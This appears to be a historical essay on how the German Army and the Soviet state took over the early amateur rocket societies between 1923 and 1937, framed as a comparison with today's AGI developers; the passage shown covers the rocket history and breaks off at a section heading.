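# How the German and Soviet militaries absorbed the early rocket societies, and how far AGI developers resemble them

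## The rocket societies and what they wanted, 1923–1932

In the 1920s small groups of engineers, students and writers in Germany and the Soviet Union set out to build rockets that could carry people into space. By early 1934 the state had taken over rocket development in both countries. The societies no longer existed, and many of their best engineers had moved, or would soon move, into government establishments that built weapons. How did that happen, and could it happen to the people now trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system able to do most intellectual work that people do? These AGI developers are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which say they are building AGI, and the researchers and online communities from which they recruit. People compare them with the rocket societies because they too began as a few enthusiasts with a goal that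 most experts thought fanciful, and because armed forces now want what they make.

"Capture" is a useful word for what happened to the societies if it has a fixed meaning. Here it means that a patron gains control of a technical community's people, facilities, publications and aims. A patron controls the people when they depend on it for their living or may not leave it, and the facilities when it owns the workshops and test grounds or can shut them. It controls the publications when it decides what members may print, and the aims when it decides what the work is for. A patron can gain control of any one of these without the others. A ministry can own a laboratory and still let the staff choose their own problems and publish what they like, as many universities do, and an army can buy a device from people it has never employed.

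### What a liquid-fuel rocket is

A rocket moves by throwing gas backwards. It does not need air to push against, although much of the public in the 1920s thought it did. Space has no air to burn fuel with, so a rocket also has to carry its own oxygen. The old gunpowder rocket packs fuel and oxygen together in one solid charge. A liquid-fuel rocket keeps them in separate tanks, for instance alcohol in one and liquid oxygen in the other, and feeds both into a chamber where they burn.

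The choice between powder and liquid fuel matters because the speed a rocket can gain depends on how fast its exhaust leaves the nozzle. If the exhaust speed is *u*, and the rocket has mass *M* with full tanks and *m* with empty ones, it can gain a speed of *u* × ln(*M*/*m*). To leave the Earth for good, it must reach about 11.2 kilometres per second. At an exhaust speed of 1 kilometre per second, about the most black powder can give, the full rocket would have to weigh some 73,000 times as much as the empty one, which nobody can build. At 2.5 kilometres per second, which liquid oxygen and alcohol can reach, the ratio drops to about 88. That is still very hard to achieve, but engineers can at least discuss how to do it. Both ratios leave out gravity and air drag, which raise them, and the dropping of empty tanks on the way up, which lowers them.

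By 1930, very few people had made a liquid-fuel rocket engine work. Robert Goddard, an American physicist, had flown the first liquid-fuel rocket in 1926, over a distance of no more than about 60 metres, but he kept his technical results to himself. Winter (1983), in *Prelude to the Space Age*, a history of the rocket societies, concludes that Goddard therefore had little influence on other builders. They had to work everything out for themselves. Liquid oxygen is colder than minus 180 degrees Celsius, while the flame a few centimetres away is hot enough to melt the chamber that holds it. The fuel and oxygen must arrive under pressure, in the right proportions and in the right order, or the engine can explode. German, American and Soviet groups all worked on the eventual solution to the heat, which was to cool the chamber by running one of the liquids around the outside before burning it.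 The amateurs mostly put off the separate problem of making the rocket fly straight.

### Oberth's book and the German craze

Hermann Oberth, a physician's son from Transylvania, worked out a theory of space rockets as a student and submitted it as his doctoral dissertation. The astronomer Max Wolf at Heidelberg rejected it in 1922 because its subject was unorthodox. Oberth published it the following year as *Die Rakete zu den Planetenräumen* (The Rocket into Interplanetary Space), an 87-page book full of equations, covering propulsion, guidance, life support and re-entry. *Engineering Consent* (Petersen, 2005), a dissertation on the engineers who later built the V-2 missile, sets out Oberth's main claims. He argued that the technology of the day could already lift machines above the atmosphere, that with more work they could go fast enough to escape the Earth, and that people could ride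 in them in reasonable comfort. He also thought such ships would probably pay for themselves within a few decades, under conditions he mostly left unspecified.

These ideas were not wholly new. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a provincial Russian schoolteacher, had published the mathematics of leaving the Earth in 1903, and Goddard had speculated in print about hitting the Moon with a rocket in 1920. But hardly anyone in the West could get hold of Tsiolkovsky's work, and Goddard wrote cautiously. Oberth, who had not heard of Tsiolkovsky until 1924, wrote as if competent engineers could solve the remaining problems over the next several years. Unlike readers of Jules Verne's fiction, his readers could check whether he was right if they could follow some of the algebra.

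The book sold slowly until Max Valier took it up. Valier was an Austrian war pilot, a writer on the occult and a very good lecturer. In 1924 he published a popular version, which contained glaring errors but sold briskly, and he toured Germany and Austria to promote it. In the spring of 1928 he and Fritz von Opel, heir to the car firm, drove rocket-powered racing cars in public, the second time before about 2,000 people on the Avus track in Berlin. Rocket sleds, gliders, railway cars and even bicycles followed. The film director Fritz Lang made *Frau im Mond* (Woman in the Moon), and the studio hired Oberth to launch a real rocket for the premiere in 1929, but he failed. The cars, which ran on black powder, attracted public interest and money but did not advance the development of a liquid-fuel engine.

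The German society came out of this publicity. Early in 1927 Valier suggested to Willy Ley, a young writer on space travel, that enthusiasts should form a club to pay for experiments, and Ley approached Johannes Winkler, an engineer in Breslau. The Verein für Raumschiffahrt (VfR, the Society for Space Travel) formed in Breslau that summer, by one account in the back room of a tavern. Its declared purpose was to develop large spacecraft that would one day travel to the stars. Nearly a fifth of the members in the first month were engineers, and Oberth and the French pioneer Robert Esnault-Pelterie later joined. One common estimate puts the membership at about 500, but Petersen counts more than 1,000 members by late 1929.

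At first the society mostly raised money, through dues, recruitment drives and the sale of cheap souvenirs. It also published *Die Rakete*, the first periodical devoted entirely to rocketry. Winkler edited the journal, which had readers in several countries and ran articles on engines, trajectories and life support. At the end of 1929 the leaders stopped printing it to save money for experiments. This backfired, because the journal had held the members together, and without it they stopped sending money. The society thus gave up most of its publications by choice, before any patron had asked it to.

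Industry also worked on liquid-fuel rockets. Valier persuaded Paul Heylandt, whose Berlin firm made liquid oxygen, to back an engine, which exploded on 17 May 1930 and killed Valier. A brief attempt in the Reichstag to ban rocket experiments failed. Heylandt stopped the tests, but two of Valier's assistants, Walter Riedel and Arthur Rudolph, carried on. Both later held senior posts in the Army's missile programme, so not all the engineers the Army hired came from the society.

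### The Raketenflugplatz

Rudolf Nebel, a former fighter pilot with an engineering degree but little engineering experience, had talked his way onto Oberth's film project. When the project collapsed, he got hold of the equipment the studio had paid for. During 1930 he raised money from private donors and, quietly, 5,000 marks from the German Army. That September he rented a disused munitions depot in the Berlin suburb of Reinickendorf for a nominal sum and named it the Raketenflugplatz, or "rocket airfield". It covered nearly two square miles of swamp and wooded hills, with two cart tracks and no telephone. The state owned the land, so the VfR's hold on it was weak from the start.

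Electricians, draughtsmen, sheet-metal workers and engineers left unemployed by the Depression worked without wages in exchange for free food and a place in a dormitory on the site. A nearby soup kitchen provided food, Siemens added cheap meals, Shell gave petrol, and other firms gave nuts and bolts, paint, sheet metal, liquid oxygen and a motorcycle. Wernher von Braun, who joined in 1930 as an eighteen-year-old about to start university and later led the technical work on the V-2, recalled that Nebel once described the nearness of space travel so vividly to a director of Siemens that the man gave him a large quantity of welding wire. The group had little use for it, so Nebel gave it to a welding shop in return for a skilled worker's labour.

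Their first rocket was the Mirak, short for *Minimumrakete*, which began as a version of Oberth's film rocket. In Petersen's reconstruction of a test, the crew fixed the engine inside a metal container that drew cooling water from a barrel, and mounted it on a balance to measure the thrust. They attached a thermite cartridge to light it and poured in the liquid oxygen by hand. Then everyone took cover except one man on the surrounding earth bank, who shouted orders to a colleague in a shed with no view of the engine. The colleague lit the cartridge, sent petrol through the flame, and only then let in the oxygen. The assembly blew apart if the oxygen went in first, and the chamber wall melted through if the cooling water failed.

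After a Mirak blew up in September 1930, the group redesigned it and named the new type the Repulsor, after a spaceship in a novel. The engine sat in the nose and pulled the tanks behind it. This arrangement, copied from powder rockets, made stable flight almost impossible, and Repulsors flew low over the people who had launched them. Even so, the larger ones reached altitudes of up to about 1.5 kilometres, a remarkable result for men living on soup-kitchen meals.

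Late in 1931 a Repulsor came down on a local police barracks. No one was hurt, but the police restricted further launches. A rocket could carry no more than five kilograms of fuel, and each new engine had to pass three static tests before it flew. Launches could take place only on weekdays between seven in the morning and three in the afternoon, never in wind, and with notice to the police. The fuel limit restricted the size of the society's rockets, and the limits on launching slowed its research on guidance, where it needed research most.

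The group also kept poor records. Its members did not systematically record pressures, fuel flow or exhaust speed, and they hardly ever wrote down the results of a launch. Without those numbers, an engineer trying to build a bigger engine has to guess at each new size. Petersen credits the men with careful machining and real progress, but still calls the Reinickendorf site "little more than a flophouse for technically proficient spaceflight aficionados". The details call for some caution, because the amateurs kept few papers and the war destroyed most of those. Nearly everything known about daily life at Reinickendorf comes from memoirs by Ley, von Braun, Nebel and a few others, written after the V-2 had given each of them a reason to tell the story in a particular way.

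Most of the memoirs agree that the men wanted space travel first. The handbills asked the public to "help build the spaceship", and the group also advertised mail rockets, fast passenger flights and weather research (Nebel wrote about weapons as well). Politics seem to have divided them less than one would expect. Rolf Engel, one of the engineers, recalled that his friends split evenly between Communists and National Socialists and that this never affected the work. Petersen thinks Engel's book deeply self-serving, so this may be too rosy. The men were certainly unpaid, though. They could leave whenever they liked, and anyone who could offer them a salary and a proper test stand could easily make a case for joining them.

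### Tsiolkovsky, Tsander and the Soviet craze

Soviet enthusiasm for rockets began partly as an echo of the German enthusiasm. In October 1923 the newspaper *Izvestiia* ran a short item on Oberth's book and on Goddard's supposed plan to shoot a rocket at the Moon. *Deep Impact* (Siddiqi 2004) traces what followed. Tsiolkovsky, then sixty-six and living in Kaluga, was stung that foreigners were getting the credit, and within weeks he reprinted his 1903 work with money from friends. Newspapers reported that the Moon rocket would launch on 4 July 1924, but Goddard had no such rocket. After the date passed without a launch, a Moscow society held a lecture about the affair in October, and so many people came that the mounted militia had to control the crowd.

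*Space Enthusiasms* (Siddiqi, 2015) reports that the secret police arrested Tsiolkovsky on a charge of treason, that the authorities promised him a stipend and withdrew it, and that he was close to destitute in the early 1920s. His supporters and the popular science writers Yakov Perelman and Nikolai Rynin made him famous, though later Soviet writers liked to present him as rescued from obscurity by the revolution.

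Tsiolkovsky's motives were also stranger than the official portrait allowed. Hagemeister (2021), in *Konstantin Tsiolkovsky and the Occult Roots of Soviet Space Travel*, argues that his calculations grew out of his own "cosmic philosophy". Siddiqi (2008), in *Imagining the Cosmos*, finds two sources for Russian enthusiasm about spaceflight, a modern faith in technology and an older mystical tradition called Cosmism, which sometimes clashed and sometimes blended. Many of the Soviet enthusiasts wanted something close to salvation. There is little sign of this among the enthusiasts in Breslau or Berlin, except perhaps in Valier.

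Friedrich Tsander, an engineer from Riga, wanted to build a spaceship. In 1922 he left his job at a Moscow aircraft-engine factory to design it, and his former workmates collected money to support him. It was to take off as an aeroplane, climb to about 28 kilometres, and then switch to a rocket engine that would burn the melted aluminium of its own fuselage. He told his workmates that old people would keep their health more easily in space and that the inhabitants of Mars might have inventions to share. He also claimed to have discussed his plans with Lenin, though Siddiqi (2007), in *Making Spaceflight Modern*, judges that the meeting almost certainly never happened. Soviet authors repeated the story for decades as proof of the Party's foresight.

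In April 1924 about a dozen students at the air force academy in Moscow formed a section to study rockets, which soon grew into the Society for the Study of Interplanetary Communications ("communications" meant travel). Its programme included lectures, a bookstall, films, a small rocket that could reach 100 kilometres, and a line on military uses. Tsander joined at once but was disappointed that the society did not plan to start building straight away. One public lecture sold out two days ahead, and nearly 180 people in the audience signed up on the spot. The society soon faded because the state took no interest in it. In 1927 another group of amateurs, also without state support, put on an exhibition of spaceship models in Moscow that drew schoolchildren, workers, policemen and the poet Mayakovsky.

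By the early 1930s the conditions for that kind of activity had gone. Siddiqi points to the end of private publishing, which had paid for most of the literature on space, and to the growing national passion for aviation, which drew the same young people toward goals that seemed more real. He doubts that the regime set out to suppress the craze, since it had hardly ever noticed it. Soviet enthusiasts therefore lost their independent publications before any military patron took an interest in them. The VfR had similarly lost its journal, though it had closed the journal itself.

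### GIRD

Tsander founded the Moscow Group for the Study of Reactive Motion, known by its Russian initials as GIRD, in September 1931. "Reactive motion" covered both rockets and jets. The group worked under Osoaviakhim, the Soviet mass society for defence, aviation and chemistry, so from the start it had a sponsor with military purposes, which the VfR never had. According to Siddiqi, the government gave GIRD no official funding at first and the members paid for projects themselves. According to other accounts, Osoaviakhim supplied some initial money, but too little to build anything. The members joked that the initials stood for "group of engineers working for nothing". Tsander went full-time in April 1932, while most of the others came in the evenings after their regular jobs. Branches opened in Leningrad, Kharkiv, Baku, Tiflis and several other cities.

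Sergei Korolev, who would later run the Soviet space programme, took over GIRD from the ailing Tsander in May 1932. He was an aircraft engineer in his twenties who had worked on a heavy bomber, and he had come to rockets because he wanted to put one on an aeroplane. The group split into four brigades. Tsander's built engines, Mikhail Tikhonravov's built rockets, Yuri Pobedonostsev's worked on air-breathing jets and test equipment, and Korolev's worked on rocket-powered aircraft. Tsander still wanted to reach Mars, but Korolev's brigade wanted to build a rocket glider, which an air force could understand. Money from the Red Army's office for military inventions soon allowed GIRD to pay its people, who numbered about sixty by 1933.

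Their first rocket to fly went up on 17 August 1933. It flew for 13 seconds and reached 400 metres, well short of the best Repulsors. Siddiqi counts it as the first Soviet liquid-fuel rocket, while Winter classes it as a hybrid because only one of its two propellants was liquid.

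## How the German Army took over liquid-fuel rocketry, 1929–1937

By August 1933, when GIRD's first rocket flew, the German Army had been running its own liquid-fuel programme for nine months, and the Raketenflugplatz had only a few months left. The Army had first paid outsiders for rockets and research. Late in 1932, under the Weimar Republic, it hired a student and built a test stand. Amateurs could still turn the Army down then, and some did. The Army could close the field to others only after Hitler came to power, and it then stopped nearly everyone else in Germany from building rockets.

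### Why the Army wanted rockets

Colonel Karl Becker, who ran the ballistics and munitions section of Army Ordnance, the Army's weapons office, took up rockets in 1929. He had a doctorate in engineering and worried that the older officers despised technology. Petersen traces his interest in rockets partly to the public craze of the late 1920s and partly to the secret rearmament that the defence minister, Wilhelm Groener, had begun in autumn 1928. So the rocket cars helped bring rocketry to an office that could pay for it.

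Many histories explain the Army's interest in rockets by a loophole in the Versailles Treaty of 1919. The treaty limited the size of Germany's army and the calibre of its guns but left out rockets, which had little military importance at the time. Walter Dornberger, an artillery captain who joined Becker's section around 1930 and later ran the rocket programme, gave the same explanation. In *The German V-2*, a paper he read in Philadelphia in 1962, he said the Germans wanted a superior new weapon that the treaty did not prohibit.

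In that form, the story is probably wrong. In the National WWII Museum's *Wernher von Braun and the Nazi Rocket Program* (2019), the historian Michael Neufeld calls the omission of rockets from the treaty "unimportant" and the usual account a mythology. Anatoly Zak, who compares the published accounts of the early programme on his website, argues that the Army hid its legal and illegal weapons equally well, so it had little reason to care which were legal.

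The minutes of a meeting on 17 December 1930, which Petersen cites, support the same conclusion. Becker told the officers in charge of rearmament that a rocket could replace heavy artillery and could also deliver poison gas. The treaty banned gas, so someone looking for a legal weapon would hardly have recommended the rocket for delivering it. Colonel Erich Karlewski, who headed the testing branch, backed Becker. He hoped that the rocket might be the invention to bring Germany "rapid liberation", and he feared that another country would get it first. The treaty did matter, but indirectly. It left Germany with a small army and few heavy guns, which gave officers good reason to look at unproven ideas that a stronger army could ignore.

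Groener authorised rocket research at the end of 1929. At first the Army mainly wanted a powder rocket with a range of five to eight kilometres, cheap enough to fire in large numbers and carrying gas to make up for its poor aim. Liquid fuel was a side interest, and not everyone in Ordnance believed in it. In 1931 a branch chief reported in writing that a liquid-fuel rocket could never lift itself off the ground. He had some evidence, since the engine that Ordnance was testing gave about 27 kilograms of thrust, while the engine and its tanks together weighed about 180. Dornberger recalled that this report almost ended the work.

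### Buying from outsiders, 1930–1932

Becker first asked Captain von Horstig, with Dornberger as his aide, to find out what anyone in Germany knew about rockets. They found very little, and industry and the technical universities had no interest in rocket propulsion. The Army normally developed its weapons with private firms, but it set up its own workshop for rockets. Dornberger later said this was because no competent firm was interested and only a military site could keep the work secret.

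He overstated the first reason. In October 1931 Becker approached Paul Heylandt, the oxygen manufacturer whose firm had backed Max Valier. Heylandt's engineers had by then built a car engine that was cooled by its own fuel and gave up to 160 kilograms of thrust. According to Zak, Becker considered buying the engine but settled for a study of the best shape for a combustion chamber and nozzle. Heylandt signed the contract in December and delivered the results by the end of April 1932. So at least one firm was willing to work on liquid-fuel rockets if the Army paid. Secrecy was therefore the stronger reason, and Zak notes that the foreign connections of German companies and universities also worried the officers.

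Becker had been paying amateurs even longer. In 1930 he had quietly given Nebel the Army's 5,000 marks to launch Oberth's film rocket. Nebel then talked openly about where the money had come from, so Becker broke off contact and did not answer a confidential memorandum Nebel sent him on long-range artillery. In May 1931, just as the Repulsors were starting to fly, Becker gave Ordnance's aviation section a negative assessment of the society's work.

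Other inventors were a worse risk. Newspapers and people in the Nazi movement had promoted Wilhelm Belz as a rocket expert, but when Dornberger went to look, he found an ordinary powder rocket inside a huge sheet-metal dummy. In Hanover he met Albert Püllenberg, who was working with great enthusiasm in miserable conditions, and told him to come back with an engineering degree. Püllenberg did, and Dornberger hired him.

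### The demonstration at Kummersdorf

By the spring of 1932 the Repulsors were flying regularly, and Nebel persuaded Becker to look again. Becker, Dornberger and von Horstig went to Reinickendorf in civilian clothes at least once, and perhaps more often. The group wrote down almost none of its results, so the officers had to see a rocket fly to judge its engines.

On 23 April Becker offered Nebel 1,367 marks, payable only if a flight at Kummersdorf, the Army's proving ground south of Berlin, succeeded. The rocket had to deploy a parachute and, at the top of its path, release a red flare, apparently so that instruments on the ground could measure its height and range. The sum was modest, about four and a half months of the stipend that the Army soon paid von Braun.

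The press kept writing about Nebel, and he may have kept talking to reporters. *By Rocket to America*, published in New Zealand's Auckland Star on 11 June 1932, reported that he and Johannes Winkler were racing each other to send mail from Europe to America in an hour or two. Nebel had no rocket that could do this, and the reporter wrongly thought his rockets ran on powder. Such publicity made him a poor partner for officers who wanted a surprise weapon.

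To hide the visit, Ordnance ordered Nebel, von Braun and Klaus Riedel to arrive at Kummersdorf with their rocket at four in the morning. Nebel did not tell the board, which annoyed several of his colleagues. Zak found four dates for the test in the literature, from May to August 1932. It almost certainly took place on 22 June, the date given in Thomas Breit's *Endlich verortet* ("Located at Last", 2025), a study of the first test stand that relies on German and American archives. The Army's report on the launch is dated the following day.

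The rocket climbed to roughly 600 metres, tipped over until it was flying level, and crashed about a mile away before the parachute opened. Becker and Dornberger were there with Erich Schumann, a professor of physics at the University of Berlin, and several others from Ordnance. In its report, the Army conceded that the engine had run well for many seconds, but it ruled out closer cooperation with Nebel on the grounds that he could not keep a secret and made claims he knew to be untrue.

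Zak thinks the officers called the test a failure as an excuse not to pay. They had a fair case under the terms of the offer, since the parachute never came out, but the report does suggest that they objected more to Nebel than to his rocket. Two days after the flight, Becker had a design for a concrete test stand at Kummersdorf, which his superiors at first turned down. Breit reads the design as Becker's response to the failed flight, though the speed suggests he had been considering the idea for some time.

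### The offer and the split

Becker was still willing to let individual members of the society continue working on rockets if they did so under the Army's direction and on its ground. Nebel refused. According to Zak, he had had enough of military control during the war, and Klaus Riedel felt the same way. Nebel had been seeking the Army's support for two years, so he must have objected to its supervision and not to its money.

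Von Braun wanted a compromise. His father was in the cabinet, and von Braun had been the group's go-between with Becker, whom he found broad-minded and "a scientist through and through". He later recalled defending the publicity, because the group depended on it, but agreeing with Becker that the next stage of the work was impossible at Reinickendorf. Becker then offered him a job. Nebel suspected that the Army meant to get the group's hard-won experience through von Braun.

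After the war, von Braun wrote that Nebel and Riedel had let him go unwillingly, and that he had hoped to help them from inside the Army and to shelter his friends there if the Raketenflugplatz failed. Zak calls this a "backdated prophecy". It did come true for several of them, but von Braun wrote it when he already knew the outcome and had good reason to present the move as a favour to the group.

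Meanwhile, Nebel found a much richer backer. That summer Franz Mengering, an engineer with friends on the Magdeburg city council, came to Reinickendorf with a theory that people live on the inside of a hollow sphere, which he wanted to test by firing a rocket at the far side. Nebel probably did not believe it, but he got 35,000 marks from the city, about 25 times what Becker had offered. In return he promised a rocket for Pentecost 1933 that would carry a man, who would jump out at the top of the flight with a parachute. So the group had an alternative to the Army's money in 1932, but it lacked a steady income, proper instruments and, increasingly, confidence in Nebel.

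### Von Braun's contract and his secret thesis

Books give 1 October, 1 November or December 1932 as the start of von Braun's work for the Army. Breit settles the date using the contract, which survives in Huntsville, Alabama. The Army made its offer on 20 October, von Braun started at Kummersdorf on 3 November, and the contract is dated 27 November. Von Braun himself remembered starting on 1 November, two days too early. Ordnance finished the test stand in December.

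Von Braun was twenty and had completed only part of an engineering degree. Becker and Schumann offered him an income, a test stand and a doctorate together, which nobody else in Germany could have done. The arrangement depended on both men holding academic and military posts. Schumann headed Ordnance's research department and a physics institute at the University of Berlin. Becker was an honorary professor at the same university and, by 1934, a dean at the city's technical university. They wanted to put military research on a scientific footing, so they brought doctoral students to Kummersdorf, von Braun among the first. He skipped the rest of his engineering course, became a doctoral candidate in physics under Schumann, and received 300 marks a month from the Army, though Petersen notes that he was not yet formally its employee.

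In April 1934 von Braun finished his thesis on the design, theory and testing of the liquid-fuel rocket, and he received his degree on 27 July. The Army classified the thesis at once and filed it under the vague title *Über Brennversuche* ("On Combustion Tests"). Breit found a draft among von Braun's papers that has 29 photographs, while the official version has 20. One of the missing photographs shows the test stand after an explosion, and Breit suspects that Becker or Schumann removed it to hide the failure, along with other secret details. Keeping the draft was a considerable risk for von Braun before 1945. The thesis did not appear in print until 1960.

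Von Braun could have told a newspaper anything he liked at Reinickendorf, but the Army controlled what he could publish from the beginning, before its officers had decided exactly what his rocket was for.

### Who moved, and when

According to Dornberger, the Army's programme started with four men: himself, von Braun, a skilled foreman called Heinrich Grunow, and Walter Riedel, a designer who had worked with Valier at Heylandt's firm and was not related to Klaus Riedel. But Petersen and Breit both find that Riedel joined only in January 1934, so for the first year the group consisted of an officer (Dornberger), a student (von Braun) and a mechanic (Grunow). Riedel had worked on Army contracts at Heylandt before he joined, which may be why Dornberger remembered him as one of the first.

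Riedel complained that Kummersdorf had hardly any proper engineering drawings, only hand sketches. The Army's main objection to the amateurs had been their poor record-keeping, and after a year its own shop still had some of the same problem.

Arthur Rudolph, Valier's other assistant, took longer to join the Army's program. Heylandt had to dismiss him in 1932 because of the Depression. Rudolph and his foreman, Alfons Pietsch, asked for money from the SA (the Nazi Party's paramilitary force, to which Rudolph belonged), then from the country's main scientific foundation and various firms, but all of them refused. In the spring of 1933 the Army gave the pair a contract for an engine. Pietsch squandered the money and disappeared. Dornberger found another 300 marks, and Rudolph finished the engine while living on unemployment benefit of seven and a half marks a week. After Rudolph successfully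 demonstrated it in August 1934, Dornberger hired him on condition that he leave the SA.

Most of the leading men of the Raketenflugplatz did not join the Army's rocket programme for years. Klaus Riedel, Hans Hüter and Kurt Heinisch went to the electrical firm Siemens when the site closed, and took much of the equipment with them. Von Braun later brought them to Peenemünde, the rocket centre that the Army opened on the Baltic coast in 1937. Klaus Riedel came only in August of that year, after the Army had paid for a rocket patent that he and Nebel held.

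| Recruit | Came from | Joined the Army's rocket work |
|---|---|---|
| Wernher von Braun | VfR | November 1932 |
| Heinrich Grunow | VfR | Late 1932 |
| Walter Riedel | Heylandt | January 1934 |
| Arthur Rudolph | Heylandt | After August 1934, perhaps in 1935 |
| Klaus Riedel | VfR, then Siemens | August 1937 |
| Hans Hüter, Kurt Heinisch | VfR, then Siemens | Later, at Peenemünde |
| Albert Püllenberg | Hanover rocket group | After his engineering degree |

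The Army never took over the VfR as a body. Before the move to Peenemünde, only two of the recruits whose origins are known came straight from the society, which had had at least 500 members. One was a very able member and the other was a mechanic. The Army also took on two of Heylandt's men, and it trained or recruited the rest elsewhere. Even the Raketenflugplatz could not have filled the Army's payroll. About fifteen craftsmen lived there at one point, by von Braun's recollection in Winter, while the payroll had reached about 80 people by late 1935, according to one of the counts that Zak lists. Other VfR members joined later, one at a time, when they no longer had a rocket site of their own.

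### How the field closed, 1933–1934

Becker had long wanted to end public rocket tests, but under the Weimar constitution he had no way to forbid them. Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, and nine days later he told his cabinet that the next five years must go to rebuilding Germany's armed forces. In April the government began to give the Army money outside the normal budget. According to Petersen, Ordnance seized the chance to spend more on its own rockets and to suppress everyone else's.

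The amateurs were not clearly behind on engines at that point. In a draft table of German rocket motors, Zak credits Nebel and Klaus Riedel with an engine of at least 250 kilograms of thrust in March 1933, when von Braun's first engine at Kummersdorf produced about 140. But the VfR was already breaking up. The man-carrying rocket for Magdeburg was an embarrassing failure, and the society's leaders began to distance themselves from Nebel. In September its president, Hans-Wolf von Dickhuth-Harrach, and vice-president, Willy Ley, accused him of fraud with the society's money, expelled him and cut the society's ties with the Raketenflugplatz.

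Dickhuth-Harrach announced the expulsion in the VfR's newsletter in November 1933 as part of a national clean-up, and thanked Hitler for making honest business respectable again. He may have meant it, or he may have hoped it would protect the society, which it did not.

Taps had leaked for years in unused buildings at the Raketenflugplatz, and a city official presented the group with an enormous water bill. The group could not pay, so the city cancelled the lease. Accounts place the end of work there between September 1933 and January 1934, and Zak dates the end of the VfR's own activity to that January as well. The bill may have been only a pretext. The story comes largely from Ley's memoir, and Petersen, who accepts it, adds that Ordnance was also pressing the group to stop and that nobody could have resisted that pressure. The two causes are hard to separate here, but nearly all the other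 private groups had gone by the end of 1934 without a water bill being involved, so the Raketenflugplatz would very probably have closed anyway.

The Army closed rocket groups by hiring their leading experts, as it did with Heylandt's men, or by pressuring the rest until they gave up. It also denounced Nebel to the Gestapo for breaking secrecy, and he was briefly under arrest in the summer of 1934. Nobody was to fire rockets in public any more. Ordnance took in only specialists who would follow its secrecy rules, and those who refused had nowhere else in Germany to do serious work on rockets.

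The closure was incomplete. According to Zak's list of rocket groups, Püllenberg's circle in Hanover lasted until 1939 and a new Society for Space Research started in Breslau in 1937. Neither could compete with the Army for money or engineers. After 1934 Germans could still be space travel enthusiasts, but they could hardly build a large rocket except for the armed forces.

The Army gained control of people and publications this way without owning the Raketenflugplatz. It didn't need the site because its own, at Kummersdorf, was much better. There, three concrete walls, each about five and a half metres long, formed a bay with a sliding roof and metal doors. The crew watched the engine in mirrors from a room full of gauges behind the back wall. Liquid oxygen and alcohol ran into the engine from tanks on the walls, so nobody had to pour the oxygen by hand. At first, von Braun could use only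 half of the bay.

### From a test stand to the A-4

Dornberger recalled that the first firing at Kummersdorf, a few days before Christmas 1932, ended in an explosion that wrecked the test stand. The group had started the liquid oxygen and alcohol flowing and lit them with a torch on a long stick. Repairs took three months. Von Braun remembered a first success in January 1933, with about 140 kilograms of thrust for a minute. One of the sources that Zak compares dates it to 4 March, which fits better with three months of repairs.

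Engine thrust grew to 300 kilograms, and alcohol replaced water as the coolant. Ordnance called its rockets *Aggregate* ("assemblies"), so the first was the A-1. The designers put a heavy spinning section in the nose to keep the rocket steady, but this made it nose-heavy, and it never flew. Early in 1934, A-1s blew up on the stand and ruined the test gear. Later that year another explosion killed three people, including Dr Wahmke, one of the Ordnance men at Nebel's demonstration.

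For the A-2, the designers moved the gyroscope, the spinning mass that holds a rocket on its course, to the middle of the body. On 19 and 20 December 1934 they launched two A-2s, nicknamed Max and Moritz, from the North Sea island of Borkum. Both reached about two kilometres. After two years of Army funding, the rockets flew only a little higher than the best Repulsors, but they flew steadily, which the Repulsors had never done, and their designers had measurements to use for the next rocket.

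More money came in 1935. The new air force wanted rocket engines for aircraft, and Major Wolfram von Richthofen, one of its leading development officers, visited Kummersdorf that January. By the summer engineers were testing a Heinkel fighter fitted with a rocket engine. The rocket engineers also began planning a much larger site. They could not fire long-range rockets from Kummersdorf without sending them over towns, so they needed a remote place on the coast, with its own laboratories, wind tunnel and workshops. By December they had chosen one near Peenemünde, a fishing village on the Baltic island of Usedom, and in April 1936 the Air Ministry bought the land for 750,000 marks.

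Up to this point nobody had told the group what its rocket should do. The Army's general purpose was clear, since Becker and Karlewski had talked of replacing heavy guns in 1930, but Dornberger insisted that his group never received a written requirement for a weapon from anyone between 1932 and 1945. The group worked on engines, and the big rocket was "only a somewhat hazy dream". Becker had been funding the work with money from other divisions, but it now needed more than he could find that way. In January 1936 he told Dornberger that to get more money, he had to "prove that your rocket is of military value".

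In March, Dornberger met von Braun and Walter Riedel in their office at Kummersdorf to discuss the size of the test stands for Peenemünde, which depended on the size of the rocket. By his own account, after an hour he banged his fist on the table and told them what kind of rocket he wanted.

Dornberger used the Paris Gun, with which the Germans had shelled Paris in 1918, as his benchmark. It threw about 10 kilograms of explosive 125 kilometres. He asked for 100 times the explosive, about a tonne, at twice the range, about 250 kilometres. The rocket was to miss by no more than 0.3 per cent of its range, or about 750 metres at full range, while a conventional gun might miss by 4 or 5 per cent. Troops had to be able to move it in one piece through small villages and, on a single railway wagon, through any tunnel in Europe. That limited it to 12.8 metres in length and 2.7 metres across the fins.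 These figures became the specification of the A-4, the missile that the Nazi propaganda ministry later called the V-2.

The group calculated that the rocket had to reach about 1.6 kilometres per second by the time its engine cut out. Ignoring gravity and air drag, which raise both figures, a rocket burning liquid oxygen and alcohol has to weigh only about 1.9 times as much full as empty to reach that speed, compared with about 88 times to leave the Earth. An engineer who wanted to go to the Moon could therefore see the A-4 as a first step, while a general could see it as long-range artillery.

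The planned rocket was still far beyond anything the group could build. Its engine had to give about 25 tonnes of thrust for 65 seconds, and their largest engine gave 1.5 tonnes. They had to shut the engine off when the rocket was within one part in a thousand of the right speed, and they did not yet know how to measure its speed in flight. Many experts also thought it proven that no finned body could fly stably above the speed of sound, and the rocket would have to fly at more than four times that speed.

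Almost everything known about the March meeting comes from Dornberger, who had every reason to remember himself as the one who took charge. His outline is believable, though, because the specification is plainly an artilleryman's. Nobody thinking first of spaceflight would have started from the Paris Gun or worried about getting the rocket through village streets. The Army did not need to order von Braun to build a weapon, because Becker made the money conditional on a military use and Dornberger supplied one.

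That same month General Werner von Fritsch, the Army's commander-in-chief, came to Kummersdorf and watched three engines fire, the biggest with about 1.6 tonnes of thrust. Construction began at Peenemünde in August 1936, and about 300 men moved in in May 1937. The engine specialists under Walter Thiel stayed at Kummersdorf because the large test stands at Peenemünde were not ready, and the last of them left in the summer of 1940.

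## How GIRD became part of a Soviet state institute, 1931–1936

Nebel could turn down the German Army in 1932 because a city council was willing to pay him. Korolev had no similar backer. By then the Soviet Union had hardly any private firms left, its private publishers had closed, and GIRD belonged to Osoaviakhim, which trained civilians for war. Any substantial funding had to come from a state office. The Soviet state therefore moved GIRD from one office to another, without having to break up an independent society. Most of the fighting over what the engineers should build came afterwards.

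### The Red Army begins to pay

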